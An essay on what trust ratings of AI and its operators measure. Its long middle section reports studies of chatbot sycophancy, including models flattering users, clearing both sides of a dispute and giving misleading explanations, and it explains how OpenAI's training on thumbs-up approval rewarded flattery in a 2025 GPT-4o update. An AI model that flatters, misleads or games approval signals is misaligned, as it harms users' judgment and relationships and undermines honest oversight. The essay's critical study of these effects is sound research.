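Philip Nickel's account keeps moral expectations of the system but places the obligations on its developers. A doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives it some of her own authority and expects it to work as it ought to, and the developers have a duty to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi note that this looks like trust in the developers, and Margit Sutrop says that it is. Durán and Pozzi disagree with Sutrop, pointing out that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. Even so, a company that cannot predict what its product will do still decides whether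 to release it, how closely to watch it and what to do about complaints.

Others accept that machines lack good will and commitments, and define trust in AI separately from trust in people. They argue that reliability is not enough, because a system can do well in testing and still be unfair. Some systems for detecting skin cancer, for example, perform significantly worse on dark skin. On their view, trust in AI and trust in people both require reliability and also have an ethical requirement, and both give people some assurance when they are vulnerable. Donati also takes a middle position in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, arguing that dealings with autonomous systems involve more than reliance on an object but less than "genuine" trust.

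This is a reasonable use of the word, and the unfairness it describes is real. But people choose a skin-cancer detector's training images and decide whether to sell it before anyone has tested it on dark skin, so an ethical requirement on the system is in practice a requirement on them.

### The debate in 2026

The disagreement has continued as AI systems have become more like agents. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research discuss AI that gathers and produces knowledge with little supervision. They mostly set aside what goes on inside the machine and hold that its effects matter whether or not it has beliefs. They would base trust in such systems on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. Outsiders could check all of these without surveying users.

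*Honesty and Its Limits* is closer to Ryan, since it holds that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. It takes no position on whether an AI system could be one, but argues that developers must be consistent. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude discusses Claude much as if it were a person, so it can coherently ask for honesty. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be safe because it lacks agency, so *Honesty and Its Limits* concludes that his argument should appeal to the system's reliability, as one would with a calculator, and not to its honesty.

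This dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats it partly as a question of what we want to use the concept of trust for. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four worldviews that interpret trust differently. If experts use the word in different ways, survey respondents probably do too.

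### What a rating of software can mean

If Ryan is right, software cannot be judged morally, so a high trust rating for it reflects only how well people expect it to perform, and moral information can come only from people's attitudes to the operator. If his opponents are right, the rating may combine expectations about performance with expectations about fairness or honesty, and a single number does not show how much of each it contains. A researcher can avoid taking sides by asking separately about performance and moral conduct, and about the software and its operator.

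Ratings of software can still provide indirect evidence about its operator. If users find a chatbot candid because it flags uncertain answers, they are responding to a decision by the company, which could have trained it to sound certain. Ratings provide this evidence only about decisions that affect what users see.

### Questionnaires

Many studies of trust do not make clear what they are measuring. *Challenges and Trends in User Trust Discourse in AI* (Sousa, Cravino and Martins, 2023) cites a review of 23 empirical studies, only seven of which explicitly defined trust.

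The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust is more precise. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed it to study people's trust in robots. Respondents rate how well each of 20 words or phrases describes a robot, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). The items form five scales, grouped into performance trust, the belief that a system is capable, and moral trust, the belief that it has integrity.

| Part | Scale | Examples of items |
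|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | skilled, capable |
| Moral trust | Ethical | principled, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | kind, considerate |

A single average would hide this distinction. A product that scored 6.5 on both performance scales and 2.5 on all three moral scales would average (2 × 6.5 + 3 × 2.5) / 5, or 4.1. So would a product that scored 3.5 for performance and 4.5 for morality, although users would see the first as capable but without much integrity and the second as clumsy but fairly decent.

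Respondents can also mark an item as "does not fit", so someone who agrees with Ryan doesn't have to call a robot kind or unkind. Researchers should report how many people do this. If 80 out of 100 respondents decline to rate a delivery robot's integrity and the other 20 give it a 6, the average of 6 describes only a fifth of the sample, probably the people most inclined to see the robot as a person.

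To learn about an operator, a researcher has to ask users to rate the company on the same items. "Principled" and "has integrity" are natural things to ask about a company, but the answers are still beliefs and may be unwarranted.

The items about transparency need particular care. Of the 172 papers on trust and AI ethics principles that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed trust in the context of transparency and explainability. The assumption that openness builds trust was common, but the evidence was mixed, and in some cases transparency may have reduced trust. Full transparency may also leave users with less to take on trust, like the driver who inspects every packet of data that leaves her phone. A company that opened its records to inspection might therefore behave better without earning a higher trust score.

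### Following advice and continuing to use a product

People's answers can differ from what they do, so researchers also study behaviour. A common method in psychology is to ask someone for an estimate, show her some advice, and let her revise. The weight of advice is the distance she moves divided by the distance she would have moved by adopting the advice completely:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

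Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes, an app predicts 60, and she changes her estimate to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 minutes toward the app's figure, so the weight she gave its prediction is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the app, and 1 would mean she accepted its figure.

The weight a person gives an app's advice can reveal something a questionnaire misses, because someone who calls an app excellent may still ignore it when it matters. But the weight also depends on what the person already knows. A driver who has just moved to the city might give the app a weight of 0.75, while a taxi driver with 20 years' experience gives it 0.25, even if the taxi driver thinks more highly of the company. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes trust from observed reliance, and adds that people can accept AI outputs with too little scrutiny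 or be too sceptical of useful advice.

Whether users check a system's advice is a useful second measure of trust, alongside whether they follow it. *Caveat usor* describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. On that view, a driver who follows every route but first compares it with a rival app does not trust the first app much, and a study that recorded only her route would miss this. But she is usually checking whether the route is fast, so neither following nor checking reveals much about what she thinks the company does with her data.

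Continued use is the easiest behaviour to measure because the operator already has the records. But it is a poor sign of trust when leaving is hard, even if users stay after a scandal. Duenser and Douglas give the example of people who have to use a technology at work although they distrust its developer.

### One navigation app in two cities

In an invented case, a courier firm requires its 200 drivers in each of two cities to use the same navigation app. The app gives good routes, but the company behind it sells records of the drivers' movements to a data broker without telling the drivers or the courier firm. A newspaper in the first city reports the sale, but the news never reaches the second. After a year, a researcher collects the following results.

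| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers still using the app | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Suggested routes that drivers follow | 88% | 88% |
| Performance rating of the app, out of 7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Moral rating of the company, out of 7 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

In the first city, every driver uses the app and most follow its advice, yet they think very badly of the company. These results are compatible because continued use reflects the courier firm's rule, route-following reflects the quality of the routes, and the moral rating reflects the newspaper story.

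Since the drivers are not free to stop using the app, their continued use is almost no evidence about the navigation company's ethics. Route-following and the performance rating are evidence of competence. Competence has some ethical importance, because an app that sent vans down unsafe roads would put drivers at risk, and they would probably notice. But neither measure is evidence about the sale of the drivers' records, because the sale does not change the routes.

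A researcher could learn more from how often drivers follow suggested routes by comparing trips with and without a conflict of interest. Suppose the company earns a fee whenever a driver buys fuel at certain filling stations. The researcher looks only at trips where the suggested route and its main alternative take equally long, and finds that drivers usually follow 85% of suggestions, but only 60% when the suggested route passes one of those stations. Since the routes are equally fast, the gap suggests that drivers suspect the company of steering them for money. To find out whether they are right, the researcher would have to check whether the app favours routes past those stations more often than travel time can explain.

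The moral rating is the only measure in the table that concerns the company's integrity, and in the first city it gives the right general impression. But the company treats drivers in both cities identically, and its rating is 3.5 points higher in the second. The difference comes from what the drivers know. A consultant who surveyed only the second city would find that drivers think the app is excellent and the company fairly decent, and might advise other courier firms to adopt the app.

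The researcher could make the second city's ratings more useful by asking drivers what they expect to happen to their records. Some may answer that the company deletes the records every month. Others may think the law forbids selling them, so they trust the law at least as much as the company. Both answers are factual claims that she can check against the company's contracts and the law.

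## Systems that gain trust by doing harm

A chatbot can win trust through the same behaviour that harms its users, whereas selling drivers' records did not raise the navigation company's rating in the invented case of the two cities. The best evidence that a chatbot can do this concerns sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

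In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 11,587 prompts. About 3,000 were ordinary requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. The researchers used only posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault. The remaining prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

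The paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0% because readers had ruled against every poster, while the models affirmed the poster's action in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

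The rates for ordinary requests and harmful acts leave out replies that took no explicit side, and most replies took none. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Users would therefore see explicit approval much less often than the 87% figure suggests. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old by now. They were tested between March and August 2025, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

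### Three experiments

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had found these authors at fault, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Each participant read either a sycophantic reply that defended the author or a critical one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other as unjustified.

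The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones.

| | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling of being in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chats, the first difference was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the second was half a point. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Half of the letters written after a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those written after a critical one. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider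 their point of view.

Yet participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. The researchers measured trust with the questionnaire that separates performance trust from moral trust. In the first vignette experiment and the live chats, performance trust was 6 to 8% higher after sycophantic replies, moral trust was 6 to 9% higher, and participants were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. All three were also higher in the second vignette experiment.

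The vignette experiments come close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust changes with trustworthiness. If the forum was right about the four authors, the critical reply was the better advice, but the sycophantic reply gained more trust. The increase was small, at less than half a point out of seven for moral trust in the live chats. It could still put the more sycophantic of two similar chatbots first in a ranking by user trust. If many products gained trust in this way, high trust could count as evidence against ethical conduct.

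In the second vignette experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had written all the replies. Participants who thought the reply came from AI rated it about one point lower on moral trust and half a point lower on performance trust. But the supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Someone who used a trust survey to measure influence would therefore have wrongly concluded that the replies labelled as AI did less damage.

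### What the experiments leave open

The participants lived in the United States and the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of its readers, so the results may not hold in places where people think differently about apologies. A bigger problem is that none of the experiments included a neutral reply. The live chats compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some participants to apologise when they were in the right. It is also unclear how much flattery raised trust and how much criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

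Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives and had affirming language removed from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the critical chatbot.

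People prefer flattery even when the alternative is not harsh. In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but the two groups' ratings of the practical advice did not differ significantly. If these users had given only an overall rating, the sycophantic chatbot would probably have scored higher for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

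In July 2026, *Science* published an exchange about the human baseline. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable result of training models on users' preferences. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both sides in the blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* and reports Meng's main objection that popular online comments and expert replies may not represent real social life, where people flatter one another too. A friend who hears about your quarrel is probably more likely to take your side than a stranger on Reddit.

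In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral and objective. Judgments from paid online workers led to the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a comparison with people close to the user would widen or narrow the gap.

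Meng's objection matters for the 49% figure, which would change if the comparison were with friends instead of strangers. It matters much less for the experiments, which compared one chatbot reply with another. Even if a chatbot flatters its user no more than a friend does, it could still make them less willing to apologise.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Models from 2026 still often take the user's side. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 replies from four of them. They adapted a test from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much. The test uses posts from the same Reddit forum and looks for four signs: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the situation, and moral sycophancy, the researchers'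 term for telling both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault.

Klem and Peters tested each model in its consumer app and through the interface developers use to build it into their own software. The table shows how often the signs appeared, averaged over all four.

| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
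| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These figures overstate the problem if read as rates of harm, since softening criticism is often just tact. Moral sycophancy is harder to excuse. In one test conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. If a chatbot tells the teenager that the anger is justified and tells the mother that she did nothing wrong, it has probably misled one of them, though both may be pleased with it. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the developer interface and in 43.0% in the app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app than through the developer interface.

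Most research on sycophancy uses the developer interface, as did 96% of the 113 studies in one review. For three of these four models, such tests would have underestimated the sycophancy that ordinary users see. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may give their consumer apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, although their study could not identify the cause of the difference.

Sycophancy was less frequent in a study of real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude for advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are not comparable with the 63.8% for Claude in the table, because Klem and Peters used conflicts in which flattery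 was especially likely and counted tactful phrasing as sycophancy, whereas Anthropic's sample included many questions about health and careers. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the judge.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, twice the rate in other conversations. The users who objected most to criticism were therefore the most likely to stop receiving it, and they may well take the chatbot's agreement as a sign that it listens.

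Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write practice scenarios, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests of relationship guidance. The company cannot say how much of the improvement came from those scenarios, because much else changed between the two models. Anthropic reports that its later Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users would presumably dislike those replies, so a fall in approval could mean that a model has become less sycophantic or that it gives more "wet blanket" replies.

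### When approval becomes the target

Companies can also make sycophancy worse by training on users' approval, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score each reply, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

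The balance between the signals matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented scores, that a woman asks whether she was wrong to read her sister's diary. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 4 for quality and 9 for approval. The total reward is a weighted average:

reward = (weight on quality × quality) + (weight on approval × approval)

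If quality has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest reply scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.0, so training makes honesty more likely. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the honest reply scores 6.2 and the flattering one 7.0, so training makes flattery more likely, although nobody at the company has decided that the chatbot should flatter people.

OpenAI thinks that something similar happened to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new signal and changes to the model's memory. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

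Approval can be a reasonable measure of quality but a bad training target. Suppose the chatbot drafts 100 replies to the woman who read the diary. Among 95 of them, better advice gets higher approval ratings, up to 8. The other five assure her that sisters should have no secrets, and users would rate these 9. Across all 100 drafts, approval and quality mostly go together, but training that rewards the highest approval favours the five bad replies. As such replies become more common, approval becomes a worse guide to quality, just as exam passes did once league tables counted them.

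A thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than trust in the chatbot, but sycophancy can raise both. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Rewarding a chatbot for high scores on a trust questionnaire would therefore create much the same incentive as rewarding it for thumbs-ups.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the old version with the new one by giving the new one to a small number of users, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

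The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery would probably do well on such a test. The expert testers' judgment was vaguer but more independent of what the company had trained the model to do.

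OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The company found that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

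### Whether users would correct the error in time

A defender of user approval could say that OpenAI measured it too soon. A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading a reply. Someone who quits her job because a chatbot called her plan brave may feel differently after six months without work. If companies trained their models on users' satisfaction over a year, bad advice would lower the models' scores.

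The April update gives this reply some support. The update drew a public backlash, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, that weekend. Although users' approval had helped get the update released, their complaints helped get it withdrawn within days. A company that ignored its users would probably have taken longer to find the fault.

But this fault was unusually easy to notice because the model's manner changed suddenly for many people, who remembered how it had behaved the week before and could compare examples online. Milder sycophancy had attracted less attention. The flattering replies in the vignette experiments came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the update, and participants trusted them more than the critical replies.

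In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy approval could do harm.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and understanding than other participants found the alternatives, and they felt more understood by it as the three weeks went on. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives, which they rated at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

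The difference is small, the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, and three weeks is a short time. Some users may come to regret the advice after a year. But the result points to a weakness in the defence of long-term satisfaction. The harm from sycophancy appeared in participants' ratings of their dealings with other people, while their ratings of the chatbot stayed high. A company that asked these users every week how satisfied they were with its product would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A user who fell out with a friend might even like the chatbot more, because it seemed to be the only adviser that still understood her.

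Trying other chatbots would not necessarily change users' minds either. In another experiment by the same researchers, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, which were not labelled. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was objective.

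A company could get better long-term evidence by asking what happened after people took the advice, such as whether the user and her sister are speaking again. It could then compare these outcomes with how much people trusted the adviser.

### Warning users about flattery

Another possibility is that users would correct the error themselves if told about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

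The plain AI label had no detectable effect on trust, perhaps because everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The two warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. None of the labels significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, so the warnings did not clearly protect people from the chatbot's influence.

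The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. The warnings reduced participants' feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the margin of error allows for a true reduction of about 0.2, which would be as large as the fall in moral trust. A small benefit is therefore possible. Still, even a warning that described the fault exactly reduced trust only slightly. This matters for the disclosure test, which is whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other relies on to maintain it.

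### Explanations that mislead

A system can also win trust by giving reasons that sound convincing but have little to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose a lender's chatbot tells a rejected applicant that her credit history is short. This is true, but it misleads her about why the lender turned her down, because she would have got the loan if she had lived in a richer district. She may think better of the lender than if it had told her nothing, and much better than if it had told her about the district.

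The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues included similar explanations. The researchers had told the sycophantic chatbot which side to take before the conversation began, so the reasons it gave could not have determined its verdict. Yet participants often described it as "objective" or "fair", and according to the 2025 preprint, some praised its "honest assessment". Participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the critical chatbot, whose verdict the researchers had also fixed in advance. They apparently could not tell from a reasoned reply whether the reasons had determined the verdict.

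Flattery also seems to do more harm when the adviser appears objective. In the second vignette experiment, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, leaving them feeling more in the right and less willing to make amends. The researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so some other difference between participants could explain part of this result.

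Explanations can also make people overconfident about their understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on warning labels, cite two studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that wrongly believing they understand how a system works makes people rely more on its advice. They suggest a warning could backfire this way. Someone who has read that a chatbot flatters people may feel able to see through the flattery, and so believe its next compliment.

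The evidence that a friendly tone gains trust is weaker. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content in their first vignette experiment. Warmth had a modest effect on how people saw the chatbot and no significant effect on how they judged the conflict. The main danger of warmth may be indirect, since Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic.

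Misleading explanations become more likely if a company trains a system to increase users' trust. If the lender rewarded its chatbot for explanations that increased applicants' trust, the chatbot would learn to mention the short credit history and leave out the district. An honest explanation would earn a lower reward because it would give applicants a good reason to distrust the lender.

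## What a breach of trust shows about harm

The rejected loan applicant may one day learn that she would have got the loan if she had lived in a richer district. She will probably feel betrayed, and she will be right to think that the lender harmed her. But the harm occurred when the lender refused the loan, perhaps years earlier, and it would have been just as great if she had never found out. Inferring harm from a sense of betrayal gives the right answer in her case, but in others it can lead us to see harm where there was none or to miss harm that did occur.

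A breach of trust is a failure to do what one was trusted to do. Harming someone leaves them worse off, but wronging them may not. The lender breached the applicant's trust by judging her unfairly. This wronged her, because the lender owed her fair treatment, and harmed her, because she went without the loan. She felt betrayed only when she learned of the breach.

A breach of trust can also happen without a hacker. Facebook at first denied that Cambridge Analytica's use of its users' data was a data breach. The O'Reilly chapter on the five Cs accepts that this was technically correct, since no intruder had stolen anything, but still calls the incident a breach of trust.

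The table shows how differently the four can combine.

| Case | Breach of trust? | Discovery | Harm | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL publishes its users' web searches (2006) | Yes | Within days | Loss of privacy; further losses unknown | Yes |
| Strava's map reveals military bases (2018) | Probably, through carelessness | After two or three months | A danger to soldiers, but no reported attack | Arguable |
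| A camera company's employee secretly watches customers | Yes | Not at the time | Perhaps none before discovery | Yes |
| A lender unfairly refuses a loan without explanation | Yes | Often never | The loss of the loan | Yes |
| Facebook alters users' feeds to study their moods (2012) | Disputed | After more than two years | Very small on average | Disputed |
| Eventbrite's terms let it film customers' events | Disputed, since it disclosed them | When customers read the terms | None known | Disputed |

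### Two well-meant releases of data

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million web searches by more than 657,000 Americans. It had replaced each person's name with a number, but *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) shows that this gave little protection. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who said "My goodness, it's my whole personal life" and confirmed that the searches were hers.

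AOL apologised and explained that a team had released the data without authorisation, hoping to help academic researchers. The release clearly breached users' trust, but it is harder to establish whether it harmed them. Arnold lost some privacy, which many people would count as a harm in itself. False conclusions could also have harmed her. Her searches included "hand tremors" and "bipolar", so a stranger might have thought she was ill, but she often looked up medical conditions for worried friends. An insurer that made the same mistake could have cost her money, though Barbaro and Zeller do not report that this happened.

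When Strava posted its activity map in November 2017, nobody noticed at first that it put soldiers in danger. *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging* (Sly, 2018) reports that the problem became public only in late January, after a 20-year-old Australian student zoomed in on Syria. The map had by then exposed soldiers for two or three months without making any of them feel betrayed.

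Strava had taken some care. BetaNews' *Strava says military users should opt out of heatmap feature* (2018) quotes the company's explanation that the map combined over a billion anonymised activities and excluded those that users had marked as private. In a city, thousands of overlapping routes hide each runner, but in the Syrian desert hardly anyone except soldiers and other foreign personnel wore a fitness tracker. The few bright lines there showed where they jogged and perhaps patrolled, even though the map named no one. Users could opt out, but University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018) notes that the "Private By Default" setting was off by default.

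An analyst told Sly that the map was a clear security threat, although the location of most of the sites was already public. Sly mentions no attack that used the map. If someone had used it to plan an ambush, the harm would have been terrible, and some of the victims might never have used Strava, but the company's conduct would have been the same.

### Wrongs without loss, and losses without anger

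In 2023 the FTC alleged that an employee of Ring, which makes home security cameras, had spent several months watching thousands of recordings of female customers in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Before then, the women had presumably lost no money and felt no distress, but he had already wronged them. Anyone who considers any loss of privacy a harm would say he had also harmed them. Either way, the women's feelings at the time did not reflect how he was treating them.

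By contrast, the unfairly rejected loan applicant has suffered a real loss but does not feel betrayed until she learns about her district. The same can happen to a policyholder whose insurer rejects a valid claim without giving a reason. An operator that explains its decisions may therefore face more anger than one that makes the same decisions without explaining them.

Users can also be angry about a breach that nobody has established. O'Reilly's *How data privacy leader Apple found itself in a data ethics catastrophe* describes the backlash after a software developer tweeted that his Apple credit card had a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The story spread widely and led to an official investigation. The article accepts that Apple may not have discriminated, but its title still describes the backlash as an ethical catastrophe. In 2021 New York's financial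 regulator reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, which was what most people had been angry about, but it criticised the poor explanations that customers had received.

Eventbrite's customers, by contrast, were right about what its terms allowed. But the company had disclosed those terms, and if it never filmed an event against an organiser's wishes, it took nothing from its customers. They objected to a power the company had reserved for itself.

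### Facebook's experiment on its users' moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their feeds to test whether moods spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The software left some friends' posts with positive words out of one group's feeds, and some with negative words out of another's. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when the feed loaded, depending on the user. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

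People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 than a comparison group, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. These average effects are tiny, but some people may have changed much more than others. The average would fall by one word per 1,000 if everyone wrote one fewer, or if one person in 20 wrote 20 fewer and nobody else changed. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, and the study did not check whether anyone had become seriously unhappy.

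Many people were furious when the paper appeared in June 2014. The researchers had argued that users consented to the experiment when they accepted Facebook's data use policy. Kashmir Hill then reported in *Forbes* that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. The journal added an expression of concern because Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

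The experiment also had defenders, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer. Facebook was always choosing which posts to show, and nobody had asked users to approve each change to the formula. If a company may change the formula to get more clicks, it seems odd to object when it changes the formula to learn whether its product makes people sad. A ban on such experiments would leave users exposed to the same influences and keep everyone ignorant of their effects.

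This is a good reason to study feeds, but a weaker reason to do it without asking. Facebook could have invited volunteers, or at least told the participants afterwards. People have a claim to decide whether to take part in research, however little it upsets them. If Facebook wronged its users, it wronged the participants whose mood never changed as well as any who became sadder. The defenders' comparison may also count against Facebook's ordinary practice, since a change made to get more clicks could affect people's moods just as much.

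The anger over Facebook's experiment was a poor measure of harm. The experiment involved fewer than one in 1,000 Facebook users, so nearly everyone who felt betrayed had not been in it. Facebook had not told the participants, so they could not know they had been included.

### What a sense of betrayal responds to

For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, so people feel betrayed when they are met with ill will or indifference. This explains why they readily forgive an honest mistake. But good intentions do not excuse everything. In Baier's example, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple means well but is still open to complaint. The same would be true of a company that experimented on users' moods for the users' eventual benefit.

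Other accounts start from obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Margaret Urban Walker's view that people who trust others expect them to act as they should, whether out of good will, pride in their role or fear of a penalty. On Hawley's account, trusting people means expecting them to keep a commitment. Both accounts make AOL's case simpler than Baier's does. The team that released the searches meant well, so on Baier's account one would have to argue that its carelessness showed too little good will. If AOL had at least an implicit commitment to keep the searches confidential, it broke that commitment whatever the team intended.

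An obligation is also easier for an outsider to examine than a motive, because a company's promises are often in writing. Implicit commitments are harder to examine. A user may believe that a company has made one when it has not, and Hawley's broad notion of commitment gives limited help in deciding who is right. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley also doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If she was right, it may be hard to say whether a company has betrayed its customers or only disappointed them, but it could still have broken its word.

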